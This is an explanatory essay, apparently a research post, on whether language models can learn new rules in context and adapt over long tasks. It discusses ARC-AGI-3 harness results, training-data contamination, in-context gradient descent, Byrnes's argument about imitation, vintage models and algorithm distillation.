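For Astra, memory made more difference than reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness with reasoning turned off, 34 points above its best result in the standard harness. In the standard harness, Astra also did better with reasoning off (35.2%) than on the low setting (17.5%), possibly because a model with no private reasoning thinks in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. TNW also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's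 7.8%, as its own launch coverage had done, because the two models used different harnesses. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) similarly argues that changing a game's description or what the agent observes creates a different test, even if the underlying task is the same.

ARC Prize prefers the standard harness for comparing models because it is the same for every company, and thinks a future AGI should be able to win with only the notes it chooses to keep. But OpenAI's harness seems fairer for comparing models' fluid intelligence with people's, because a person playing the game remembers what she was thinking a moment ago and would do much worse if she forgot it after every move. OpenAI's harness also matches how the company trains its models, so some of the gain may come from familiar working conditions. The lower score from the standard harness still indicates how much worse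 a model can do when it has to decide what to write down.

Some harnesses do more than manage memory. In early tests, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on other games. One harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. Its builders had presumably supplied much of the strategy that worked on the first game. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reports that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with it, compared with 30.16% on the leaderboard. This is a vendor's claim about its own product. If the score is from the public games, it's weak evidence, because the foundation has released a harness that scores 100% on those by replaying human moves.

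### Is it reasoning, or practice and brute force?

The early scores were expensive. The o3 preview cost about $200 per puzzle to score 76% on ARC-AGI-1, and about $20,000 per puzzle to score 88%. A commenter on the forum post that suggested models have mostly crystallized intelligence argued that they still relied partly on brute force in 2026. GPT-5.5 was using 40,000 to 60,000 tokens of reasoning on a single ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, about half the length of the first Harry Potter book. A person who spends 2.3 minutes on a puzzle could say at most about 550 words to herself, even at four words a second. The comparison is rough because much of human thinking about grids is visual, but the gap is very large.

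The cost per puzzle has fallen sharply, though. On ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's o1-pro scored 1% at $200 a puzzle in early 2025, and Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 in December. The forum post on the human baseline reports that GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% at $1.90, less than the $5 a human tester earned for a correct answer. The games are still expensive. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while ARC Prize puts the cost of a human attempt at about $13 before bonuses.

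Cost affects whether anyone would use a model this way, but Chollet's definition doesn't measure it. A system that thinks for a long time but needs little experience is still an efficient learner. Learning efficiency is easier to judge in the games than in the grids, because a model that tries everything uses up actions. The winning entry in a 2025 preview competition explored as much as it could, using a network that predicted which actions would change the screen, and scored only 12.58%. Astra finished levels with fewer actions than people, so it can't have been trying moves at random. It may have considered many theories between moves, but it must also have been good at choosing between them.

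The presence of ARC material in training data is a more serious problem. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the colours ARC uses, but the prompt contained only numbers and no mention of ARC. Gemini had evidently learned the colour code from ARC material in its training data. This doesn't mean that it had seen the answers, since the test puzzles were private, and a model that knows the format still has to solve each new puzzle.

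But the model may have practised on many similar puzzles. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, a developer can ask a model to invent new puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles, enough that almost any private puzzle would resemble one the model had practised. The foundation believes that something like this happened with both grid benchmarks, whether or not the developers intended it. Targeted training can help a small model outscore a much larger one. The winners of the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition took a model with only 4 billion weights, trained it on generated puzzles and on the examples in each test puzzle, and scored 24%. The much larger o3 had scored 3.0% a few months earlier.

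ARC-AGI-3 makes this kind of preparation harder. The private games use mechanics that mostly don't appear in the public ones, and the foundation checked that no short program could solve two games at once. Developers can still inflate scores by generating lookalike games for training, as the foundation acknowledges. It tries to discount such gains on its official leaderboard, but outsiders can't see everything a company's models have trained on. The jump from under 1% to 62.7% in the six months after the benchmark became public could reflect either a real improvement in general ability or a lot of practice at small grid games.

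Even if Astra practised on thousands of invented games, it still had to discover the rules of each private game by playing it. The practice would therefore have taught it a method for discovering rules, which is a kind of fluid intelligence, though possibly a narrow one. Most of the human testers had presumably played video games before, so they had practice too. The important question is how far the method carries over to other kinds of task, such as using a laboratory instrument or reading an unfamiliar company's accounts, and this can't be tested with more grid games.

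### Other games and longer runs

Games released after a model's training data were collected are another source of evidence. OpenAI reports that Wharton professor Ethan Mollick showed GPT-5.6 Sol beating a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game too new for the model to have memorised. But the game is a sequel, and Sol's training data probably included a lot about the popular original. A single win is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the model failed or how well people do when playing for the first time. The win is a good sign, but much weaker evidence than results on the private ARC-AGI-3 games.

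OpenAI says Sol has also finished *Pokémon FireRed* using only images of the screen. The game takes a person many hours, so it tests whether a model can keep track of a long task. But it's a poor test of learning something unfamiliar, because it came out in 2004 and the web is full of guides to it. In an earlier public experiment, Anthropic's Claude played Pokémon, left itself bad notes and got stuck.

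The ARC-AGI results show only short-run adaptation, on problems that people solve within minutes. A person takes about half a minute to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and two or three minutes to solve an ARC-AGI-2 grid. The median attempt at an ARC-AGI-3 game lasted 7.4 minutes, with a hard limit of 30. The Pokémon runs used a game that takes people many hours to play, but its rules were already known. None of these results shows a model spending days on something unfamiliar and getting steadily better at it. Longer time horizons alone wouldn't show this either, since some long tasks require little new learning.

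The harness results suggest why success over minutes might not carry over to days. In these games, what a model learns has to stay in its context window, as its original reasoning or a summary. On games that people finish in minutes, Astra scored 62.7% when its earlier reasoning was discarded and 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features. Over a month of research, a model would have to summarise its summaries many times, and it might drop a detail in the first week that turns out to matter in the fourth. People can lose details too, but practice also changes how they perceive and approach a problem, without their having to write anything down. But Astra's improvement came from quite simple engineering, and better notes and summaries may work for much longer than they do now.

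### Tests that would be harder to practise for

The forum post on mostly crystallized models proposed several tests, including a game that punishes the usual habits, such as a chess variant in which controlling the centre of the board is bad. A model with mainly crystallized intelligence would keep playing for the centre and lose, while one with more fluid intelligence would change its strategy when it saw the old one failing. Trick riddles are a small version of this test. When a well-known riddle was altered so that the usual answer was wrong, older models gave that answer anyway. Newer models often notice the change.

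The ARC-AGI-3 games that models failed in May 2026 were accidentally close to a trap test, because they resembled familiar games enough to mislead the models. Astra's results suggest that this weakness can shrink quickly. A proper trap test would also need human players because, according to the post, people are often bad at traps and need time to adjust. The useful measure would be how many games a model or a chess player loses before stopping playing for the centre.

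The post also suggests testing whether models recognise when they are wrong or uncertain, notice that a situation seems contrived, and keep useful notes over a long task. Another proposal is to have a model try to make money in the real world on a large scale. That would be more open-ended than any of the ARC-AGI games, but it would be a messy test, because a model could succeed through luck or by copying a business plan from its training data.

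Perhaps the most direct proposal is relearning. Researchers would remove a piece of knowledge from a model, such as a principle of physics, and see whether it could work the principle out again from what it still knew. This would address the main problem with the other tests, where nobody can tell whether the model worked out a correct answer or remembered it. But the removal would have to be complete, because if traces of the principle survived in the weights, or if many other facts in the training data revealed it, the model could recover it without much reasoning. The researchers would also need to decide how much help to allow, since the people who first discovered the principle had experiments to learn from and, in many cases, years to think.

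## Can predicting text teach a model to learn?

Pretraining gives a model part of its ability to work out the rules of a new game within its context window. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 could pick up a simple task from a few examples in its prompt after pretraining alone, although nobody had designed the training to produce this. Predicting text rewards learning over shorter stretches, but training may still never require long-run adaptation.

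### Why learning lowers the penalty

Suppose a detective story introduces a character called Ottoline. A model can't predict the name, so it might give it a probability of 1 in 10,000, for a penalty of about 9.2. The next time her name appears, a model that uses the earlier page might give it a probability of 1/2, for a penalty of 0.7, while a model that ignored that page would incur the 9.2 penalty again. Gradient descent therefore favours weights that use earlier text.

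Training a model to predict text rewards it for easy things, such as remembering a name, and also for harder ones. A model can predict chapter ten of a textbook better if it has worked out from the first nine chapters what the terms mean and how the exercises work. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) uses the term "predictive information" for how much the earlier part of a document helps to predict the later part.

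Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured how far back text still helps a model predict the next character. They ran four fairly small models on web pages and other texts, and recorded how the prediction loss per character changed as the models were given more of the preceding text. On web pages the loss kept falling up to about 10,000 characters (roughly 1,700 words) with no sign of levelling off, though on poems it did seem to level off. They also followed one model through its training. Its predictions from short stretches of text soon stopped improving much, while those from long stretches improved more slowly, so models seem to learn to use distant text only gradually.

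The penalty could fall even if the model is learning nothing new. A longer extract makes it clearer whether the document is a recipe or a court judgment, so the model can use what it learned about recipes in training. Scheibner and colleagues don't rule out an explanation of this sort, but they calculate that it would require text to be very predictable once its type was known, at less than half a bit per character.

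### How a network with fixed weights can learn

A spreadsheet that fits a trend line produces a new line when someone enters new data, even though its formulas stay the same. A network with fixed weights can learn in a similar way if the calculation it performs is a learning procedure.

Most language models are transformers, networks built around an operation called attention. Attention computes a query from the current token and compares it with a key computed from each earlier token. It then adds up values computed from those earlier tokens, giving more weight to tokens whose keys match the query. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that a simplified form of attention can carry out a step of gradient descent on the examples in the context window.

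Suppose the context contains the examples 1→2 and 2→4 and asks for the output that goes with 3. An ordinary learner might assume that the output is *w* times the input and start from *w* = 0. Its error on the examples is

½(*w* × 1 − 2)² + ½(*w* × 2 − 4)²

At *w* = 0, the slope of this error is −(2×1 + 4×2) = −10. Gradient descent moves *w* against the slope, so with a step size of 0.2 the new *w* is 0.2 × 10 = 2. The prediction for 3 is 2 × 3 = 6.

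Attention can get the same answer without ever changing a weight. Let each example's input be its key and its output be its value, and let the query be 3. The match between a query and a key is their product, so the layer computes

0.2 × (2×1×3 + 4×2×3) = 0.2 × (6 + 24) = 6

This is the same sum in a different order. The layer's weights fix the procedure and the step size, and the examples supply everything else. If the examples were 1→5 and 2→10, the same layer would answer 0.2 × (15 + 60) = 15, which is also right. (Von Oswald and colleagues average the error over the examples, so they would call this a step size of 0.4.)

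The researchers then checked whether training alone would produce this procedure. They trained a single attention layer on random problems of this type, each with ten examples and ten input numbers, and never repeated a problem. The trained layer's predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step, and after rescaling, its weights matched the ones they had worked out by hand. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) later proved that, for problems like these, a single layer of this kind can't do better than one gradient step.

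The layer also had the weaknesses of the method it had learned, which was tuned to the problems in its training. A step size of 0.2 is exactly right for inputs of 1 and 2, but with the examples 1→2 and 3→6 it would give *w* = 4, twice the correct value. When the researchers tested the trained layer on inputs larger than those in its training, its predictions got worse in the same way as those of gradient descent with a fixed step size.

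This result shows what is possible, but commercial models may not work this way. The networks were small and trained only on these problems, and the match was less close when they used the standard form of attention. Von Oswald and colleagues expect the result to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

### What kind of data produces a learner?

Those training problems were designed so that only learning from the examples would help. Ordinary text isn't designed that way, so Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, looked for which of its properties nonetheless teach a model to learn from examples. They trained small transformers on handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence showed eight characters with their labels, then a ninth for the model to label. Each character kept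 the same label throughout training, so a model could succeed by memorising the labels. To test for in-context learning, the researchers used characters the model had never seen and gave them the labels 0 and 1 at random, so that only the examples in the sequence could help.

In-context learning appeared when the training data contained many different characters, each of them rare, and were bursty, meaning that a character tended to appear several times in one sequence. A rare character's label is hard to memorise, but easy to look up if the character has just appeared several times in the same sequence. Letting a character's label vary between sequences also helped. Natural language has all these properties. A rare surname may be absent from thousands of documents and then appear forty times in one, and the meaning of many words depends on the context.

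In most of these experiments, models that were better at in-context learning retained less memorised knowledge, and some lost part of their early in-context ability with further training. Models kept both abilities when a few characters were very common and most were rare, in about the same proportions as words in a natural language. Older recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, didn't develop in-context learning when trained on the same data.

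A study of DNA showed that the training data don't have to come from people. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested Evo2, a family of models trained to predict the next letter of a genome. They wrote 100 rules for turning one string of eight bits into another, such as reversing the string or flipping every bit. They encoded the bits as two randomly chosen DNA letters for Evo2 and as two random digits for the Qwen3 language models. They gave each model between 1 and 128 examples of a rule and a new string to apply it to.

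Accuracy rose fairly steadily with each doubling of the number of examples. With 128 examples, the two larger Evo2 models were right more than 40% of the time, and the largest Qwen3 model in the study was right nearly 35% of the time. The comparison between the families means little, because the format may have suited Evo2, which was trained on long sequences made up of only a few letters. Qwen3 copied a string unchanged only 12.5% of the time in this format, but it copies strings easily when arrows and line breaks separate the examples.

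The Evo2 result bears on Benson-Tilsen's argument that models owe their abilities to text that people used general intelligence to write. Genomes aren't a product of human thought, so Evo2 can't have picked up in-context learning by imitating human thought; predicting a sufficiently rich sequence was enough. But Evo2 learned very inefficiently. Even after 128 examples, which cover half of all possible eight-bit strings, its largest model flipped every bit correctly in only five of eight trials. A person would probably see the bit-flipping rule after a few examples.

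### Learning, or fetching a stored function?

Chollet doubts that in-context learning is really learning. In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, he writes that models are "fetching vector functions they've memorized during training". In his account, predicting web text fills a network with millions of small text-processing programs, and a prompt works like an address that selects one. If a prompt lists English words with their French translations, the model uses the list to select a program it already has, not to learn how to translate.

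His evidence includes familiar puzzles with a small change. For a few months after its release, ChatGPT would answer that 10 kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers, because the well-known trick question uses one kilo of each. He also points to the low ARC-AGI-1 scores of models that answer without reasoning. He exempts systems that adapt during a test, such as o3, so his claim is only about networks after pretraining alone. He says these have "zero ability to recombine what they know at test time".

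The attention layer that found *w* = 2 doesn't fit neatly on either side. It used a stored procedure, but that procedure was a way of learning, and the rule it found needn't have appeared in its training. People also bring stored ways of learning to new problems, so what matters is how general a model's stored procedures are. Task vectors are similarly ambiguous. They are sets of numbers inside a model that summarize the task a prompt describes. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that a model forms them by combining the examples in the prompt. If so, the model builds the summary as it reads the prompt but relies on stored weights to act on it.

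One way to test Chollet's claim is to train a model without any language. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a model with 300 million weights entirely on sequences from randomly generated programs. Each program is a small network of 8 to 32 numbers that update one another by random rules and produce one byte at every step. Some numbers change only every few steps, which creates patterns over longer distances, as in real text. Every training sequence came from a new program, so the model could predict it only by working out how that program behaved.

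The researchers then tested the model on Wikipedia text in six languages. With no context, it needed 8 bits to encode each byte, which is no better than guessing. After a million bytes, it needed between 0.9 and 2.4 bits, depending on the language. Its training data had included no text in these languages, so it had no stored program for English or Hindi.

This is hard to reconcile with the strong form of Chollet's claim, although the model is less impressive than it sounds. Much of the fall from 8 bits per byte could come from counting which characters tend to follow which. PPMd, a standard compression program that works roughly this way, reached 1.82 bits per byte on computer code, while the model reached 1.54. The model also learned slowly. After 8,192 examples of which of two three-digit numbers is larger, it was right 97% of the time when one number was twice the other, but only 68%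 when they were close. It still predicted Wikipedia less well than ordinary language models. The experiment shows that next-token prediction can produce a very general learner when every training sequence requires learning, but web text requires it much less consistently.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can recombine what a prompt gives them in *From Copying to Composition*. Their prompts define endings for made-up words. For example, *big* might add -or, *one* might add -um and *many* might add -nak. The prompt shows that "big one zud" becomes zud-or-um, and the model must then produce the word for "big many wug". Applying the definitions gives wug-or-nak, while copying the closest example gives wug-or-um. Of 17 models, six strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the right one, and three were in between. Size didn't explain the difference, since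 a model with 12 billion weights copied while one with 1.7 billion combined the definitions correctly.

So some models behave as Chollet describes and others don't. The ability to combine also arrived late in training. Between 336 billion and 630 billion training tokens, the question began to influence the answers of OLMo-2-7B, an open model, more than the closest example did. But the model didn't choose the right answer more often than chance until about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it couldn't reliably write the answer without a list of options until about 3.6 trillion. It could copy the new word and recover each separate ending long before it could combine them.

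### Patterns that models represent but can't use

A model may also form an accurate internal representation of something in its context and then fail to use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) placed 16 unrelated words on a four-by-four grid. They then generated a random walk, a list in which each word is next to the previous one on the grid, and gave a model only the list. As the list got longer, the model's internal representations of neighbouring words moved closer together, until their arrangement resembled the grid.

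The open models in the study could usually continue a list like this correctly. But when the list came in a user's message and the models had to name the next word in their reply, they often failed, though their internal maps were just as good. The researchers then added six to ten examples of a new rule, such as replacing each word with the one two places below it, and asked the models to apply the rule to another word. On the four-by-four grid, the open models were right about 40% of the time, compared with 6% for picking a word at random. When the researchers gave them the grid coordinates outright, some scored over 75%, so their main difficulty was in using a map they had formed themselves. Lepori and colleagues describe such representations as largely inert.

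Work by Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) may help to explain this. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, they found that information about which task a model is doing persists throughout the context, but the representation that can be carried over to do the task appears only at certain tokens. A pattern could therefore be present in the network but unavailable where the answer requires it.

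Lepori and colleagues also tested the reasoning models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. These did better than the open models when the words were arranged in a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. But both versions of Gemini were almost always right when the prompt described the grid. *CL-bench* (2026) tested models on more realistic material, with 500 sets of information they couldn't have learned in pretraining and 1,899 tasks that depended on it. The best model, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks.

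These scores are probably out of date. The models all came out in 2025, and GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that newer systems are much better at acting on rules they have just discovered. Reinforcement learning may have changed how those systems use what they represent. The older results are still informative about pretraining, because they show that a model can get good at predicting a pattern without being able to use it for anything else.

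### What does text leave out?

Text mostly records what people had learned by the end. A journal article presents the final hypothesis in an order that suits the reader, and includes little about what its author believed earlier. Cattell's 1943 paper presents a finished distinction between fluid and crystallized ability, and the historian who wanted to trace its origin had to read Cattell's letters to Hebb.

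To predict the end of an article, a model has to follow an explanation that someone else has already worked out and put in order. Predicting a textbook requires the same thing over hundreds of pages. This is real learning, but of the kind a student does. A researcher four weeks into a project has to decide which of her own results to trust and which early assumptions to drop. The finished article shows little of how she did this, so modelling the process would do little to help a model predict the text.

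Laboratory notebooks, diaries and the edit histories of software show people changing their minds, but a developer may cut these documents up for training. One of the models that Scheibner and colleagues used, OLMo 2 1B, was pretrained on stretches of 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words. If a developer divides a three-month notebook into pieces of that length, a mistake from the first week and its correction in the tenth never appear together, so connecting them can't improve the model's predictions.

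Training on longer stretches would solve that problem, and it might not take many of them. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich started with sequences of about a thousand bytes and lengthened them in stages to about a million. The last stage used 5 billion bytes, or fewer than 5,000 full-length sequences, after more than 30 million shorter ones. This fits Greenblatt's view that a learner needs only a few long examples once it can learn over short stretches. But each sequence came from a single program with fixed rules, so predicting the millionth byte took the same kind of inference as predicting the thousandth, only with more evidence. In a research project, by contrast, the problem changes as the researcher understands it better.

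A long document is likely to help only if its later parts depend on what a reader has learned from the earlier ones, and even then the benefit may be narrow. Yang and colleagues trained a model on another billion tokens that included real passages that define a term and later use it, but the model kept copying the closest example. Training on artificial documents that defined word endings and then asked for a new combination did help. Another set of exercises, made from rewritten real documents, taught models to follow new meanings for labels but didn't change their performance on the word endings.

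Recorded work could provide documents like that. Suppose a company records everything an employee reads and writes during a three-month project, at 10,000 words a day for 60 working days. One project would produce about 800,000 tokens. Ten thousand projects would take 2,500 person-years and produce 8 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of a ten-trillion-token pretraining run. Much of that work happens anyway, so collecting enough looks feasible for a large company if its employees agree.

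The harder problem is that the recording would miss some of the thinking behind the work. An engineer might realise over the weekend that her design can't work, and the recording would show only that she opened a different file on Monday. A model couldn't use the missing reasoning to predict the change. Asking her to write down her thoughts as she works would help, but it would slow her down, and people don't always know why they changed their minds.

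Most of the record would also be easy to predict without following what she had learned. Emails have standard greetings, and a lot of code is routine. Only a small share of the tokens would depend on how her understanding had changed, so a model that tracked those changes would have a slightly lower penalty than one that didn't. Developers could give those tokens more weight in training, but they would first have to identify them. Even a perfect record would train the model to predict what a particular learner did next, which might teach it to copy the steps of her learning without being able to learn that way itself.

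## Can a model learn to learn by imitating a learner?

In March 2026 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, argued that a model trained by imitation can copy what a learner knows but not how the learner keeps improving. If he is right, even training on a perfect record of people at work over many months wouldn't teach a language model to keep adapting over long periods. His argument depends as much on how transformers work as on imitation, and the experiments that seem to contradict him used tasks too simple to settle the question.

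### Copying skill and copying improvement

Byrnes's example is a deep Q network, a type of game-playing program from 2013. For each move it could make, the network estimates how much reward will follow. It starts with random weights and plays Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. After each move, the program compares the network's estimate for that move with the reward it got plus the network's estimate for the next position. It then adjusts the weights to bring the two closer.

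Each adjustment builds on earlier ones. Suppose an agent walks through four rooms in order and gets a reward of 1 for leaving the last. Its estimate for each room starts at 0, and each time it leaves a room, it replaces that room's estimate with any reward it just got plus the estimate for the next room. The first walk changes only the fourth room's estimate, which becomes 1. The second walk raises the third room's estimate to 1, and the first room's estimate doesn't reach 1 until the fourth walk. Learning to play Breakout well takes a very long series of such updates.

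Now suppose a developer trains a transformer on a million of the deep Q network's moves to predict its next move. The developer then freezes the transformer's weights and lets it play the moves it predicts. Byrnes accepts that imitation can copy a learner's present skill. But the deep Q network would keep improving over the next ten million moves, until it was playing in ways nobody had recorded, and he doesn't think the transformer would do the same.

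An ideal imitator could learn to learn by imitating a learner such as a deep Q network. Solomonoff induction is a theoretical method that considers every possible computer program and favours short ones that reproduce the data. With enough data, it would settle on the program that consists of the deep Q network and its rule for changing its weights, and by running that program it would go on improving. No real computer can carry out this search. Training a transformer searches only the calculations that a transformer can do with fixed weights, and finds the one that comes closest to the recorded behaviour. Byrnes doubts that any of these calculations could reproduce millions of weight changes in another network. He thinks the only practical way to find out where a large learning algorithm ends up is to run it and let its weights change, and a developer who does that is no longer relying on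 imitation.

He says the same about people. A model can imitate Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. But he doesn't think it can imitate the month of learning in a way that would let it also imitate someone who spends years building a field that isn't in the training data.

Byrnes expects someone to invent an algorithm that keeps changing a model's weights during use. He doesn't conclude that language models are stupid or that they can't lead to superhuman AI. But when commenters pressed him, he extended his claim about imitation to reinforcement learning, which he thinks also can't teach a model with fixed weights to keep learning.

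One commenter objected that ten years ago the same reasoning would have ruled out the eight-hour programming tasks that models can now do, since a programmer has to learn her way around unfamiliar code. Byrnes replied that an ordinary programmer has to learn to do these tasks, but someone who had read two billion lines of code, about a century of reading day and night, could do them by recombining what she already knew. This may be true, but it makes his claim hard to test, because he could attribute almost any success to the model's enormous knowledge.

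### A model that has never seen linear algebra

To get around this problem, Byrnes imagines a developer training a new model on text with all linear algebra (the mathematics of vectors and matrices) filtered out, along with everything that depends on it. The developer would then put one or more linear algebra textbooks in the context window and ask hard questions that the books don't answer directly. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model couldn't answer them or develop the ideas further.

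His reason is that the concepts depend on each other. An eigenvector, for example, is a direction that a matrix stretches without turning. To understand this, a reader needs to know how a matrix acts on a direction, and therefore how to multiply by a matrix. A student who starts the book gets lost in sentences like this, but after a few weeks of exercises they make sense, because her brain has changed. Her notes make sense to her for the same reason. If she had been given them before the course, she would still have needed weeks of study. A language model reads every page, and every note it writes, with the weights it had before it saw the book. Byrnes doesn't think it would help to add the notes of Arthur Cayley and Hermann Grassmann, who worked out much of the subject in the nineteenth century.

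Nobody has run this experiment. Byrnes points to AI companies' spending on training data, and says that models do worse in private codebases with many interlocking parts that aren't described anywhere online. Both observations fit his view, but also the weaker claim that models learn from context slowly or unreliably. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that a model with fixed weights can learn at least a few connected ideas, but those games require much less learning than a course in linear algebra.

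### Models trained only on old text

The closest thing to a real test comes from "vintage" models, which developers train only on old documents. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-weight model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. That text predates digital computers, so the researchers tested whether vintage models could learn to program from examples. Each prompt contained a few randomly chosen Python functions, followed by a problem from a standard programming test. Each model had 100 attempts at every problem.

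In one success, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. The model wrote the decoder by copying the function and changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understood inverse functions. But every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to an example. The vintage models improved slowly and steadily with scale, but they did far worse than models of the same design trained on web text, which includes code.

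So far this fits Byrnes's prediction, but the test was too weak to provide much evidence. The model's download page, *talkie 1930 13b base hf*, gives a context window of 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, which is too small to hold a textbook. Its training text was also poor, because software had transcribed it from scanned pages. In controlled experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old text learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same pages, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. In April, Levine and colleagues were training a larger model, meant to match GPT-3. If larger vintage models with longer context windows began writing programs that differed substantially from their examples, that would count against Byrnes's prediction.

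Later knowledge can also leak into the training data through a wrongly dated document or a modern editor's footnote. The 13-billion-weight model has learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks by questioning vintage models about 2,344 historical events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after a model's cut-off date suggests a leak. But the questions only cover events, so a model could pass this check even if its training data included a modern explanation of a scientific idea.

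A cut-off of 1930 is also too late for linear algebra, which was well established by then. A later idea, such as the theory of computation in Alan Turing's 1936 paper, would be better. The developer could give a vintage model a textbook on the subject and ask it to prove results that the book leaves out. Levine and colleagues mention a more ambitious test, suggested by Hassabis, of whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Failing that test would be little evidence for or against Byrnes's claim, because very few people who can learn relativity from a textbook could have invented it.

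### How many steps fit in one pass?

Byrnes's prediction depends on how a transformer processes text. The network is a stack of layers, perhaps a hundred in a large model. Each layer processes a token and passes its result up to the next. Through attention, layer 40 can use what lower layers computed at earlier tokens. But nothing that layer 40 computes can reach layer 4 at a later token, because information only moves up the stack.

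In one pass, a network with *L* layers can therefore do only about *L* steps that each depend on the one before. A longer context lets the network do more work in parallel, but it doesn't lengthen this chain. The attention layer that von Oswald and colleagues studied did one step of gradient descent, so a hundred such layers could do about a hundred steps, while training a deep Q-network takes millions.

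A model can lengthen the chain by writing. Each token it writes enters the bottom layer on the next pass, so *T* tokens allow about *T* × *L* steps in sequence. With 100 layers and 10,000 tokens of reasoning, that makes a million steps. But the top layers can pass their results back to the bottom layers only through the choice of token. Each token carries at most about 17 bits, and one that the model gave a probability of 1/2 carries only one bit. By comparison, one layer might pass 10,000 numbers of 16 bits each to the next, or 160,000 bits. A small deep Q network with a million 16-bit weights holds 16 million bits. Writing down all the weights once would take nearly a million tokens, and they change with every update.

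The bottleneck is less severe than these figures suggest. The network stores its activations, the numbers each layer computed at earlier tokens, and the higher layers can keep using them. Only information the lower layers need has to pass through the written text. If there is a shortcut, an imitator also doesn't have to write down another network's weights or even follow the same steps. In the four-room example, a model that had learned how such tasks work could infer after one walk that all four rooms lead to the reward.

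### Could notes do the work of new weights?

One commenter argued that stored activations can affect the next token in much the same way as changed weights, since both alter what the network computes from its input. Suppose a model works out what a matrix is and writes a clear explanation. On later passes, the early layers process this text, and the activations at its final full stop could hold a summary of the idea for later tokens to use. Pretraining rewards this, as it does other ways of using earlier text.

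Byrnes answered that the model's explanation is just another page of the textbook. If the model couldn't understand the textbook's explanation of what a matrix is, he sees no reason why it should understand its own. In his view, no text could get such a model to understand eigenvectors within a single pass.

The commenter agreed that this, if true, would rule out learning linear algebra from context, but thought a near-future model might well be able to use such a text. Textbook authors write for human students, but reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations that suit its own early layers, perhaps with analogies to things it knows well, and to try another explanation when one doesn't help. He conceded that current models are bad at this, that pretraining might not produce the ability and that reinforcement learning would be an inefficient way to get it.

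They disagree partly about how many steps it takes to understand a new concept from the best possible explanation. If understanding eigenvectors requires a chain of ten new ideas and each takes five layers, a hundred-layer model has more than enough. A field that requires a chain of a hundred new ideas would take five hundred layers. Nobody has measured these numbers, so the depth argument is more convincing for a whole new science than for a first course in linear algebra. Good notes could also shorten the chain, just as mathematicians use theorems without reproving them. But someone who doesn't understand why a theorem holds will often misuse it in an unfamiliar situation.

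Another commenter pointed out that the limit on depth would apply to a transformer however its weights were set, so it may not be a weakness of imitation. A recurrent network could pass the state of its top layer straight to its bottom layer at the next token. By the figures above, it would pass 160,000 bits instead of 17. But it would be slower to train, because it has to process the tokens of a training text in order, while a transformer can process them all at once. Byrnes accepts that a recurrent network with a large enough memory could in principle imitate all the changing weights of another network. He strongly doubts that training would ever find this solution, or that anyone could afford to run it.

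Imitation might also work if the imitator could change its own weights. A developer could start with a family of learning algorithms and use records of a person's behaviour to find the one that learns most like her. Byrnes agreed that this could work in principle. But the family would have to include a good continual learner, and nobody knows how to specify such a family.

### What did algorithm distillation copy?

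Laskin, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind reported in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022) that a transformer had learned to do reinforcement learning by imitation. They first trained ordinary reinforcement learners on many separate tasks and saved each learner's full training history, from clumsy early attempts to expert play. They then trained a transformer to predict the learner's next action from a stretch of this history covering several episodes. Because the learner was improving, the transformer could predict its actions best by taking that improvement into account. Finally, they froze the transformer's weights and gave it new tasks, with a context window that held only its own recent attempts and rewards.

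One of the tasks was Dark Room, a 9-by-9 grid with a hidden goal. The agent starts in the middle, knows its own position and has 20 steps per episode. It gets a reward of 1 whenever it reaches the goal. The frozen transformer improved from one episode to the next and needed less experience than the original learners did. It needed a context window of two to four episodes to learn a near-optimal strategy. A transformer trained only on expert play mostly failed to improve.

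A forum critique of the paper argued that the transformer had probably learned something much simpler than reinforcement learning. The Dark Room tasks differ only in where the goal is, so there are just 81 of them. An agent can solve them all by wandering until it gets a reward, then going back to that square in every later episode. Suppose the goal is three squares to the right of the start and two squares down. Once the agent finds it, that position is in the context window, and it can then walk there in five steps. Its score rises steeply, as if it had practised. The critic thought this also explained why training on expert play failed, since experts always go straight to the goal and their records don't show what to do before finding it.

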